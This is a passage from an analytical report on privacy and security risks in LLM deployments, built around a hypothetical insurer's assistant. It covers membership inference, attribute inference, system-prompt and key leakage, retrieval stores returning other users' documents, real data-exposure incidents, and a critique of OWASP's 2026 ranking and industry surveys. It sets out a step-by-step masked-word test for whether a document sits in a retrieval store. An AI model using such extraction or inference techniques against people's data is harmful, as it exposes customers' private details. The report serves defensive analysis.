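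Researchers usually report an attack's AUROC, which is how often it ranks a training record above an unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Shilov and colleagues used the same score for near-copies. Because AUROC is an average, it can hide how reliably an attack identifies particular people, which is what matters to an attacker. Many studies therefore also report the share of training records that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% or 5% of unseen ones.

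Membership inference works poorly on pretraining data. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on passages containing email addresses and got scores between 0.50 and 0.60. With 1% of unseen passages wrongly flagged, the methods identified only 1.3% to 1.7% of the training passages for the largest model, barely better than random guessing. Hayes and colleagues (2025) used the more computationally intensive kind of attack on models with up to a billion weights. According to Al Sahili and colleagues' summary of the study, such attacks can succeed, but their success is limited when the model sees each text only once, as is common in pretraining. The records most exposed to membership inference were also not necessarily the easiest to extract, so a company can't use one test in place of the other.

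Some published scores are much higher because the test was flawed. The popular benchmark WikiMIA treats Wikipedia articles about events before a model's training ended as training records, and articles about later events as unseen records. Maricato trained a simple program to classify these articles by their words. It scored 0.97 without using a language model, presumably because the words reveal when the events happened. On a fairer benchmark, which takes both kinds of text from the same source, the program scored 0.65. Adding information from the language model's answers improved its score by 0.009, too little to distinguish from chance.

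Al Sahili and colleagues had better results on a different task, telling a model's correct completions from its wrong ones. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the probability the model gave its own completion scored 0.83. Their best method, which compared how well the model predicted the ending with and without the true beginning, scored 0.88. At a 5% false-positive rate, it confirmed 41% of the correct completions. This doesn't show that the attack would work on ordinary records, because the wrong completions were text the model had generated, not real documents missing from its training data.

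The task is still realistic for an attacker who has extracted a phone number and wants to know whether to trust it. In the two fine-tuned models, the probability of the number alone scored 0.91, so the attacker could often pick out the real numbers without calling them. The insurer can make this harder by hiding token probabilities from users.

### Model inversion and attribute inference

Model inversion starts from a model's output and works backwards to the data behind it. The classic examples involve classifiers. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues took a face-recognition system and the name of someone it could recognise, then repeatedly adjusted an image to raise the system's confidence that it showed that person:

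*x*\* = the image *x* that maximises Pr(name | *x*)

The result was a blurred but recognisable face, not a copy of any training photograph, which is the main difference from extraction. A classifier outputs only labels and scores, so the attacker has to reconstruct the input, while a language model can output text it has memorised. Many people still use "model inversion" for any attack that reveals training data, so survey figures such as IBM's for the cost of inversion attacks are hard to interpret.

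In attribute inference, an attacker gives a model text and uses the model to work out something about a person. Makhlouf and colleagues use the example of an online comment that mentions traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, a price of 28 for karak (a spiced tea) and snacks, and coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games. A model could infer that the writer lives in Qatar and is about 30. It could also guess wrongly, since the example treats buying karak and snacks as a sign that the writer is a man, which is weak evidence.

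The researchers tested ten models on 525 invented conversations, asking each model to guess facts about the writer, such as age, location or occupation. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size didn't reliably predict performance across families, and Gemma 4 12B beat the slightly larger Qwen3 14B. This attack can work even if the writer's details aren't in the training data, so deduplication, unlearning and differential privacy would not prevent it. The insurer could reduce the risk by giving its assistant less of a customer's correspondence at a time and limiting which employees can ask it about a customer.

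### When a model counts as anonymous

Whether a model has memorised personal data can affect a company's obligations under European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so a company has fewer obligations if its model counts as anonymous. Opinion 28/2024 addresses when a model does. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted it in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator.

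The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and the chance of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant. The assessment must cover all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case and can ask for documents showing how the developer limited personal data in training and tested the model against attacks, including extraction, membership inference, attribute inference and model inversion.

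The Opinion sets no numerical threshold. A regulator would have to decide whether a completion rate of 1% is insignificant, and whether to count addresses the model could have guessed. An insurer that fine-tuned a model on unredacted customer emails would find it much harder to argue that the model was anonymous, because small models in similar experiments reproduced a third or more of the phone numbers that appeared only once in the data.

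## Leaks from the data around the model

The insurer's assistant can leak customers' details even if its model has memorised nothing about them. The software around the model holds instructions, claim files and records of past conversations, and a fault or an attack can expose any of them. Access checks and careful storage can often prevent this, but removing sensitive information from the training data would not.

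### Hidden context

The model can copy out hidden context as easily as any other text in its context window. Telling the model to keep the instructions secret makes a leak less likely but can't rule it out. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* cites public collections of system prompts that people have extracted from commercial products.

An attacker may not need the exact words. OWASP points out that people can work out many of an application's rules by sending it messages and watching the replies. If the insurer's assistant approves a claim for £480 but passes one for £520 to a human, the limit is probably £500.

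A leaked password or key can do a lot of harm, unlike a leaked instruction to use British spelling. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security training company SecureFlag, gives an example in which the system prompt contains the key to an outside service. Anyone who extracts the key can use that service without going through the assistant. In another example, the prompt contains the code that marks a premium customer, and an attacker uses it to impersonate one.

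The premium code is only useful to an attacker if the software accepts it from the conversation instead of checking the customer's account. OWASP argues that the main fault is leaving authorisation to the model, rather than exposing the prompt. It is less careful in its own example of a bank whose system prompt gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000. OWASP suggests that an attacker who learns the limit could exceed it, but knowing the limit doesn't help if the bank's payment software rejects transactions above it.

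The insurer should keep keys in the program that carries out tool calls. When the model calls a tool to look up a claim, the program adds the key to the database request, so the key never enters the context window. The program should also check that the customer is allowed to see the claim. OWASP recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, and giving each agent only the privileges it needs.

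### Documents fetched for the wrong person

To compare a question's embedding with those of the stored passages, retrieval software gives each passage a score such as

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

where *q* is the question's embedding and *d* is the passage's. The software puts the passages with the highest scores in the context window. The score doesn't depend on who is asking, so when a customer asks about a burst pipe, the best match may be a neighbour's claim from the same cold night.

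The software must therefore exclude documents the customer isn't allowed to read. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends retrieval stores that enforce permissions themselves. The check has to happen before the text reaches the model, because telling the model to ignore other people's claims is no more reliable than telling it to keep the system prompt secret. The store's permissions also have to be updated when access changes elsewhere. If an employee leaves the fraud team and loses access to its folder, the assistant should stop retrieving copies of those files for that person.

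The same fault can expose one company's documents to another. Suppose the insurer rents its assistant from a supplier that keeps the files of 20 insurers in one store. If the supplier hasn't separated each insurer's files, a question from one insurer's employee could bring back another insurer's contract. The supplier's server should use the employee's login, not the model's output, to restrict each search to the right company. OWASP presents this leak as a scenario and doesn't say how often it happens.

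Embeddings themselves can also leak information, although they look like meaningless lists of numbers. An attacker can compute embeddings for many ordinary sentences, train a model to recover each sentence from its embedding, and then apply that model to embeddings stolen from the insurer. OWASP warns that such inversion can recover a significant amount of the original text, but gives no success rate. Customers normally see only the assistant's answers, so the attacker first has to get hold of the embeddings, perhaps from a badly protected backup. The insurer should protect embeddings as carefully as the letters they came from, and delete both when it has to erase a customer's data.

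### Testing whether a document is in the store

According to SC Media, OWASP's 2026 list warns that attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even when login checks work. One way is to test whether a particular document is in the store, the equivalent of membership inference on training data. For example, if the insurer keeps letters from suspected fraudsters in a separate collection, a customer could test whether their own letter is there.

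*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, explains that such tests work because an assistant usually answers questions about a document more accurately when it can retrieve that document. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) describes itself as the first paper to propose a membership test for these systems. Pasting in the document and asking whether it appears in the context gives an unreliable answer, because the pasted text is in the context window whether or not the document was in the store.

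Liu, Zhang and Long (2024), in *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoid this problem by hiding some of the words. Applied to the customer's letter, their test would work as follows:

1. A small language model ranks the words in the letter by how hard they are to predict. Technical terms and proper nouns are good candidates.
2. The tester replaces some of the hardest words, spread through the letter, with numbered blanks and keeps a list of the correct answers.
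3. The tester sends the letter to the assistant and asks it to fill in the blanks. The remaining text closely matches the original, so retrieval will probably find the original if it is in the store.
4. The model fills in the blanks. It can copy the missing words if the original is in the context window, but otherwise has to guess.
5. The tester counts the exact matches and concludes that the letter is in the store if the share of correct answers is above a chosen threshold, such as half.

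On a collection of medical questions and answers, the assistant filled in about 90% of the blanks correctly for stored documents and 20% for absent ones. If each blank were an independent guess with a 20% chance of success, an absent document would reach a threshold of five correct answers out of ten about 3% of the time, and a threshold of two out of three about 10% of the time. Using more blanks therefore makes the test more reliable.

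Makhlouf and colleagues repeated the test with ten blanks and equal numbers of stored and absent documents. The table shows the AUROC for telling stored documents from absent ones.

| Model behind the assistant | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.993 |
| Phi-3 | 0.910 |
| Mistral | 0.714 |

Mistral's document store may still be unsafe despite the model's low score. Retrieval found every stored document, so the failures came from how Mistral filled in the blanks. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that some models follow the required answer format more consistently than others, in which case a differently worded request might work better on Mistral. Model size made little difference, with Llama 3.1 scoring above 0.99 at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

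They also tried a test that gives the assistant one part of a document and measures how closely its answer resembles the rest. The test was much less reliable, with scores between 0.577 and 0.895 depending on the collection.

The masked-word test requires the tester to already have the document, so it can reveal that the insurer holds a particular letter but not the contents of a letter the tester has never seen. Retrieval may also fail more often in a real document store, especially one full of nearly identical letters.

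Permission checks are the best defence for the fraud collection, because the assistant should never search it to answer a customer's question. They help less when everyone may search the store but the presence of some documents in it is sensitive. For such stores, Makhlouf and colleagues recommend limiting word-for-word retrieval and adding noise. Both could make the assistant worse at quoting the exact terms of a policy, which customers sometimes need.

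### What people type into outside services

Employees can also expose information by pasting it into a chatbot that their employer doesn't control. If a claims handler pastes a medical report into a personal account, the provider receives a copy and may keep it in the conversation history and its logs. The provider's terms may let its staff read the conversation, for example to investigate misuse. On a free consumer account, the provider may train on the text unless the user has opted out.

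Many people assume that pasted text will soon reappear in other users' answers. Because a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, several things would have to happen first:

1. The provider keeps the conversation, and its terms and the user's settings allow training on it.
2. The provider selects the conversation for training, and its cleaning software fails to remove the confidential details.
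3. The provider trains a new version of the model on the text and releases it.
4. The model memorises the details, which is unlikely if they appear only once in a large training collection.
5. Another user sends a prompt that brings the details out, and no filter blocks the answer.

A single pasted report will rarely get through all of these stages. The risk is higher for text that many employees paste, such as a standard letter containing an internal phone number. If something from the report appears in the model's answer to a stranger the next day, a software fault or a shared document store is a more likely cause than training.

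The provider's copy of the pasted text is a more immediate danger. Someone could get it by stealing the employee's password or breaking into the provider's systems, even if the provider doesn't train on it. Opting out of training therefore removes only part of the risk. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) advises companies to respond to such a paste by verifying what they have exposed, preserving the evidence, containing the risk and checking whether they have a duty to notify anyone.

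The insurer can reduce the temptation by giving staff an approved assistant, under a contract that forbids training on their conversations and sets a date for deleting them. Software on work computers can also check outgoing text for claim numbers. In early 2026 the European Parliament banned AI tools on work devices because many of them sent data to the cloud, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026). A ban is simple, but employees who find the tools useful may switch to their own phones, where their employer has even less control.

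### Ordinary software failures

Some of the largest leaks from AI services had little to do with AI. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in an open-source library. The bug may also have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

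The library handled connections to a cache, a fast temporary store of users' data. A cancelled request could corrupt a connection, and a later request would then receive data meant for somebody else. BestHub's *How a Redis Client Bug Exposed ChatGPT User Data* explains that the wrong data sometimes had the expected format, so the software accepted it. A change OpenAI made on March 20 increased the number of cancelled requests. The exposed payment details included names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

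The leaked data never went through the language model, so a filter on the model's answers would not have helped. OpenAI fixed the bug and added checks on data from the cache.

Open databases are an even simpler failure that also doesn't involve the model. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it.

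A similar leak in 2026 involved 302.ai, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Its open storage held 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Some of the logs contained birth dates and home addresses. Cybernews had no evidence that criminals had copied the files, but it couldn't rule this out. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* calls the company's response prompt, but the storage stayed open for about a month after Cybernews' researchers found it in early August.

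No model caused the 302.ai leak either. The leaked files included conversations from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, whose users had probably never heard of 302.ai. The insurer should therefore ask its suppliers which other companies handle its customers' conversations. It should also require them to restrict access to stored logs and delete old ones, so that a mistake exposes less data.

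#### Shared conversations in search results

Several chatbots let users share a conversation by creating a copy at its own web address. In 2025, search engines listed many of these copies. Nolan (2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*) reported that they included almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, and Aaj News (*Hundreds of Anthropic Claude chats exposed in search engine results*) reported hundreds of thousands from Grok. Forbes (2025) reported that Google had indexed just under 600 Claude conversations.

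Claude had the same problem again in July 2026. According to law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026), more than 200 conversations reportedly appeared in search results, some only a few weeks old. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The models played no part in publishing the conversations.

Anthropic said that users control what they share and that search engines can find a link only after somebody posts it publicly. This reasonably explains how the pages became discoverable, but it doesn't make users solely responsible. TechSpot (2026) notes that Claude told users "anyone with the link" could view a conversation, without clearly warning them that search engines might list it. A user could easily think that only the person they sent the link to would see the conversation.

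Anthropic had also told Forbes in 2025 that it blocked search engines from crawling its site, or reading its pages automatically. A search engine that finds a link to a blocked page on another website may still list the page's address. To keep the address out of search results, the site has to give a separate instruction that the search engine is able to read.

The conversations had disappeared from Google by the afternoon of July 27, but Axios could still find documents and small apps there that users had made with Claude and shared (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). Nolan found that many of the conversation links still worked for anyone who had them. Removing a page from search results therefore doesn't make it private. The insurer can turn off public sharing if its service allows this, or use links that expire and require a company login.

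#### Copilot and the confidential emails

The model was more directly involved in a fault that customers reported to Microsoft on January 21, 2026. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat was summarising emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders even when they had a confidential label that should have prevented this. The mistake was in the ordinary code that should have withheld the emails from the model. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026), customers' settings were correct, and Microsoft didn't say how many organisations the fault affected. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February but had not finished by the middle of the month.

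Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). If so, this leak was less serious than the ChatGPT bug, which showed people strangers' data. The labels still failed to keep certain emails away from the assistant. While the fault lasted, an attack like EchoLeak could have stolen more confidential text.

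A company that relies on such labels can test them by putting a made-up fact in a labelled email and asking the assistant about it. The company should repeat the test in every folder, because Copilot enforced the labels in the inbox but not in Sent or Drafts.

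## What incident records and surveys say about the risk lists

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions of its Top 10 by practitioners' votes alone. For the 2026 edition, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and built classifiers to match the records to risks. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail to sort. He said this was the first time the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

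Votes counted for 75% of the ranking and incidents for 25%. According to Help Net Security, the project's leaders didn't want one unusual year of incidents to outweigh the practitioners' votes. They thought 25% was enough to move an entry by a tier when votes and incidents differed widely.

### Where votes and incidents differed

Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top by recorded incidents. Respan describes this gap as the widest disagreement on the list. Misinformation finished seventh because votes carried more weight.

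Sensitive information disclosure ranked about the same in the votes and the incident records, and Respan reports that OWASP is more confident about this entry than any other. But the voters may have been worried about different leaks from those in the incidents, because the 2026 entry covers leaks through logs, tool calls, a model's written reasoning and the time it takes to answer. For example, the entry would rank high on both measures if voters were worried about memorised training text and most incidents involved unprotected databases.

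Invicti says disclosure is the only entry on which the rankings by votes and by incidents fully match, but Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in OWASP's September announcement that they match most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from attention to this entry. Bargury may still be right, but checking his claim would require the two separate rankings.

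### How the two rankings became one

Respan's account of the method gives the weights but no formula for combining votes with incidents. The simplest method would be to average each entry's two ranks:

combined rank = 0.75 × (rank by votes) + 0.25 × (rank by incidents)

OWASP probably didn't average the ranks. If prompt injection came first by votes and twelfth by incidents, its combined rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and an entry that came second on both would rank above it with a score of 2. If prompt injection came eleventh by incidents, the highest rank outside the top ten, its score would still be 3.5. Disclosure, if it came second by votes, would then have overtaken prompt injection unless it came eighth or lower by incidents, which doesn't fit the reports of close agreement.

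It may have averaged scores instead, which would let a large lead in the vote count for more than a small one. Let *V* be an entry's vote score and *I* its incident score, both between 0 and 1. Prompt injection stays ahead of disclosure if

*V*(injection) − *V*(disclosure) > ⅓ × [*I*(disclosure) − *I*(injection)]

For example, if prompt injection scores 0.95 on votes and 0.05 on incidents, its total is 0.725. If disclosure scores 0.70 and 0.60, its total is 0.675, so prompt injection ranks higher. But the ranking depends on how OWASP scales the incident scores. If OWASP rescaled them so that the most common category scored 1, disclosure's incident score might rise to 0.90, which would bring its total to 0.75 and put it first.

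The 25% weight therefore doesn't show how much the incidents influenced the ranking. Incident scores that were close together would have changed it very little, while widely spread scores could have moved several entries. Misinformation's rise isn't enough to work out the formula. An entry ranked last of ten by votes and first by incidents would have a weighted average rank of 7.75, which is compatible with seventh place, but many ways of averaging scores would also put it there.

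### The defence explanation

OWASP explains the low number of prompt injection incidents by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". It concludes that the public count understates the risk. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP security project, made the same argument to ReversingLabs and called the low count a sign that defences are working.

The explanation is plausible, but a low count can come about in other ways. The number of prompt injections in a database is roughly

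attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that are recorded as prompt injection

An attack appears in incident records only if somebody notices it, reports it and files it under the right heading. The table shows three invented cases that produce the same number of records.

| Invented case | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Share of successes recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
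| Good defences | 50,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Few attackers | 100 | 50% | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Attacks that nobody notices | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

OWASP's explanation matches the first row. Logs of blocked attempts would support it if they showed that attackers were trying and failing. OWASP could also compare companies that face similar attacks but have different defences. If the explanation is right, the badly defended ones should have more incidents. Successful attacks should also drop after companies install a defence, even if the number of attempts stays the same.

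Laboratory tests give the explanation some support. Claude Fable 5.1 resisted nearly all the attacks in Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, but most other companies' models were far easier to manipulate. Many businesses use these more vulnerable models, so good defences in the model can't easily explain a low count across the whole industry.

OWASP's statements also make the explanation harder to accept. According to HackerDNA, OWASP's advice on prompt injection begins by admitting that no reliable way to prevent it exists. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If both are true, many attacks should be getting through. Companies might still avoid incidents by limiting what a manipulated assistant can reach, so that a successful attack does nothing worth reporting. This would also be a defence, and evidence of it could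 appear in logs of rejected tool calls.

OWASP's argument is also difficult to disprove, because a high count would have shown that prompt injection was dangerous, and OWASP takes a low count to show that people are working hard to stop it. The same reasoning could excuse a low count for any risk that developers guard against. For example, web developers have long had standard defences against improper output handling, yet OWASP ranks that entry last.

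### Attacks that never reach a database

Some victims of prompt injection, such as anyone attacked through EchoLeak or ShadowLeak, would probably not notice and so would have nothing to report.

Researchers who find a weakness may also have nowhere to report it. HackerDNA warns security testers that many companies' programmes that pay for reported flaws exclude the model's behaviour. Others accept prompt injection only if the tester can show an effect on a connected system. A researcher who gets the insurer's assistant to ignore its instructions, but can't make it open a file, might receive no reward and never publish the finding.

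Another limitation of vulnerability databases is that they record flaws in products, not attacks on companies. EchoLeak has one entry in the US government's database, although thousands of businesses used Copilot, and it would have one entry however often criminals had exploited it. A flaw in an assistant that the insurer built for itself would probably have no entry, because these databases mainly warn people about software they might also be using.

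Other collections define an incident differently. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset distributed through the Python software repository PyPI, includes real attacks, published flaws, laboratory demonstrations and the findings of hired testers. It also has an entry for each test in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. Each of these entries describes a type of attack, whether or not anyone has suffered one. It leaves out cases of unfairness or bias unless they involve a security breach. There is no sign that OWASP used this dataset, but a ranking based on it would probably differ greatly from one based on reports of harm.

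### An independent count

Prompt injection may not be rare in vulnerability databases. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched security advisories on GitHub, a website where programmers publish and share code. An advisory describes a software flaw and lists the versions affected. They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that matched search terms such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain".

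The researchers then checked what each affected software package did. In 35 of the advisories (12%), the package had little to do with language models, but a keyword search alone would have included them. The researchers drew 100 advisories at random from the rest. Two researchers independently matched each one to the entries in OWASP's 2025 list, and an advisory could match several.

| OWASP entry | Advisories, out of 100 | Rank in OWASP's 2026 list |
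|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | 4 |
| Excessive agency | 20 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 18 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | 2 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | 6 |
| Improper output handling | 12 | 10 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | 5 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | 9 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 | 8 (as hidden context exposure) |
| Misinformation | 0 | 7 |

Prompt injection ranks third in this sample. With 100 advisories, sampling error could shift its share by about eight percentage points either way, which is not enough to bring it close to zero. Excessive agency ranks second, which gives some independent support to OWASP's decision to move it up to third.

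The supply chain figure needs more caution. Shifat and colleagues looked only at flaws in software packages that other people install, and any such flaw is a supply chain problem for those people. The entry would probably have been less common in a sample of flaws that companies found in their own assistants.

OWASP's ranking by incidents is hard to reconcile with an 18% share for prompt injection. If each of OWASP's 6,639 records had one heading, a category in eleventh place could have at most 603 of them, because ten others would be at least as large. If 18% of the records from vulnerability databases were about prompt injection, 3,350 of those records would be enough to pass that limit. OWASP must therefore have collected a different mix of flaws, drawn fewer than 3,350 records from vulnerability databases, or sorted them differently.

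Classification could explain much of the gap, because prompt injection usually appears together with another weakness. In one advisory that Shifat and colleagues describe, an attacker's text influences the values a model passes to a tool. The software sends those values unchecked to a program that runs commands. This is prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency at once. At least ten of the 18 prompt injection advisories also came under one of the other two entries, and seven came under both. A classifier that had to choose one entry per advisory could easily have put most of the 18 under an entry other than prompt injection.

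Each advisory has a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of programming errors, but no field for whether a language model was involved. For example, a flaw in the package spacy-llm is correctly classified as code injection, but that classification doesn't show that an attacker would exploit the flaw through a prompt template. The most common codes in the full set were for old problems, such as running untrusted commands and loading unsafe files. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of programming error specific to language models.

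Their sample covers only open-source packages, so it leaves out products such as Copilot. An advisory also doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw.

### How reliable automatic sorting is

A classifier's mistakes matter most for small categories. Suppose 200 of OWASP's 6,639 records were prompt injections and the classifiers labelled only 100 of them correctly. If the classifiers also mislabelled 3% of the other records as misinformation, that category would gain 193 records. Both categories could change rank even though the classifiers were right about the great majority of records.

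The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this method. Two people with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents independently, then agreed on a final answer for each. The Initiative compared eight language models with those answers, using five sets of categories, such as the type of risk and the severity of the harm.

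The two people often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.31 on severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. On the EU levels, four of the eight models agreed with the final answers less than chance would predict. The Initiative then rewrote the instructions for the EU levels, after which the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the two people's agreement on all five sets.

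That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the Initiative developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them. With ten incidents, one changed answer moves the share of matching answers by ten percentage points. The Initiative plans a larger study and will set some incidents aside for testing.

People may find OWASP's categories easier to apply to software flaws. In the study by Shifat and colleagues, two researchers' agreement scored 0.76 on a similar scale before they discussed their differences. OWASP could therefore check its classifiers against a few hundred records labeled by hand. ReversingLabs and Respan mention the classifiers in their accounts of OWASP's method but give no error rate.

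### Who reports to the AI Incident Database

Misinformation's high rank in OWASP's incident record probably comes from the harm database, because none of the 100 software advisories involved misinformation. OWASP's summary doesn't name that database. It may be the AI Incident Database, which held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, equal to about 18% of the 7,714 that OWASP collected. Adding a second harm database or leaving out a vulnerability database could have changed the ranking, even if the same incidents had occurred.

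The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary submissions from experts and the public. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that this inevitably biases the sample and that the reports vary in quality and detail. The bias would probably place misinformation above prompt injection, the two entries for which rankings by votes and by incidents differed, even if both did equal harm. Anyone can see a chatbot's false answer and send a screenshot of it to a newspaper. An injected instruction works inside a company's systems, where few people could notice it, and the company has little reason to publicise it.

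This bias could explain both of OWASP's disagreements. The defence explanation covers only one of them, and for misinformation OWASP largely accepts the incident record as it stands. Patel suggests that wrong answers have become more harmful because other programs now act on them automatically. That may be true, but OWASP would need to count such incidents to show this.

### Disclosure incidents and memorised text

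OWASP's announcement and the accounts of the list by Infosecurity Magazine, Respan and ReversingLabs do not give the share of disclosure incidents that involved memorised training data. That share would be the most useful number for a company deciding whether to worry about its model's weights or its document store.

HackerDNA's summary of the disclosure entry mentions one case of memorisation, a 2023 experiment in which Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 to extract more than 10,000 different pieces of memorised training text from an early version of ChatGPT. The summary describes most real leaks as more mundane, and gives the example of a retrieval system connected to a shared drive that contains files nobody meant to include. The leaks at ChatGPT, DeepSeek and 302.ai also came from the systems around the model.

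Leaks of memorised text could be underreported for separate reasons. Someone who gets a stranger's phone number from a chatbot may assume the chatbot invented it. If the stranger starts getting calls, the stranger has no way to trace the calls to a model. Vulnerability databases record faults by package and version, so they have no obvious place for a phone number in a model's weights. The lack of recorded cases is therefore only modest evidence that such leaks are rare, but it doesn't support treating them as the main cause of disclosure.

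OWASP could settle part of this by sorting its disclosure incidents by whether the information leaked from the model's weights, its context window or an outside store such as logs. Each kind of leak has a different remedy, so developers would also find this breakdown more useful than the entry's rank.

### What companies tell surveys

Surveys can reach companies that never report an incident publicly. IBM's 2026 study of data breaches covered 602 organisations, and 21% of them (about 126) reported attacks on AI models or applications, up from 13% in the previous study.

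All 602 companies had suffered a data breach, so the 21% does not apply to companies in general. If one company in ten has a breach in a given year, about 2% of all companies would both have a breach and report an attack on their AI. The study also excludes any company whose AI was attacked without a breach.

The rise from 13% to 21% is probably too large to be due to chance if the two samples were of similar size. But companies have also been using more AI systems, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the systems have become more dangerous to run. If half the organisations in the earlier study used AI and 80% did in 2026, then in each year about 26% of those using AI would have reported an attack.

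IBM also found that 92% of the organisations that reported AI attacks lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. How strongly this suggests that access controls prevent attacks depends on how many of the other organisations lacked them too. The table shows two possibilities, based on about 126 organisations that reported AI attacks and 476 that did not.

| Share of the other organisations without controls | Attack rate without controls | Attack rate with controls |
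|---|---|---|
| 92% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 4% |

In the first case, access controls make no difference. Even in the second, organisations with good controls might have avoided attacks because their security was better in general. The 92% therefore adds little to the good reasons for restricting an assistant's access.

#### The cost of inversion attacks

IBM puts the average cost of an inversion attack at $6.07 million. Strictly defined, an inversion attack reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. The attacker can send ordinary queries and analyze the answers elsewhere, so the victim would have trouble noticing.

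A suspicious number of similar queries in a company's logs would suggest that somebody was probing the model, but would not show whether they were copying it, testing whether a record was in the training data or trying to reconstruct that record. If customers' details later appeared for sale, the company would have to show that they came from the model and not from a stolen database. It might be able to if the details contained errors that only the model made. Few companies are likely to investigate that thoroughly, and many respondents probably use "inversion" for any leak of data through an AI system.

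A few mistaken answers can easily distort survey figures for rare events. Suppose 1% of the 602 organisations in IBM's study had suffered an inversion attack and all of them reported it, while 3% of the others reported one by mistake. About six reports would be correct and 18 mistaken, so three quarters of the cases behind the average cost would not be inversion attacks.

An average over so few companies also depends heavily on the largest losses. With 24 cases, one loss of $60 million would add $2.5 million to the average. If respondents gave the cost of a whole breach, the figure would also include damage that the attack on the model did not cause. The $6.07 million is therefore better read as the cost of some serious breaches that companies associated with their AI than as the cost of inversion. IBM sells security products and services, so it has an interest in large figures, but this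 figure would have the same problem if someone else had run the survey.

#### HiddenLayer's surveys

HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, reported in 2024 that 77% of companies had identified breaches of their AI in the past year. This is almost four times IBM's figure for 2026, even though every organisation in IBM's study had been breached, and the difference is too large to be explained by random sampling.

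The wording may account for much of the difference. "Breach" can mean that criminals stole customers' records, or that an employee downloaded a suspicious model and the security team deleted it. The choice of respondents may also matter, because a survey of people who work on AI security will reach companies that look for problems and find them. Both numbers may be right, but they can't both describe how often a typical company's AI suffers a serious attack.

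HiddenLayer's 2026 survey gives its sample as 250 people in one place and over 500 in another. The difference has a limited effect on random error, since the margin for a result of 50% would be about six percentage points with 250 respondents and four with 500. The uncertainty about who answered is more worrying than the random error. The smaller number might be a subgroup, or HiddenLayer might have combined two surveys. The results can't safely be compared with those of 2024 unless the questions and the kinds of respondent were the same.

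#### Trend Micro and Sophos

The security company Trend Micro counts published vulnerabilities in AI products. These counts do not rely on respondents' memories, but the categories overlap, so adding them up counts some flaws more than once. The same is true of Shifat and colleagues' sample of 100 advisories, where the figures for the ten OWASP entries add up to 136.

The number of reported vulnerabilities can also rise even if each product is getting safer, because companies are releasing more AI software and more researchers are examining it. People who install updates can use the count to estimate their workload roughly, but it is weak evidence of how many companies have been attacked.

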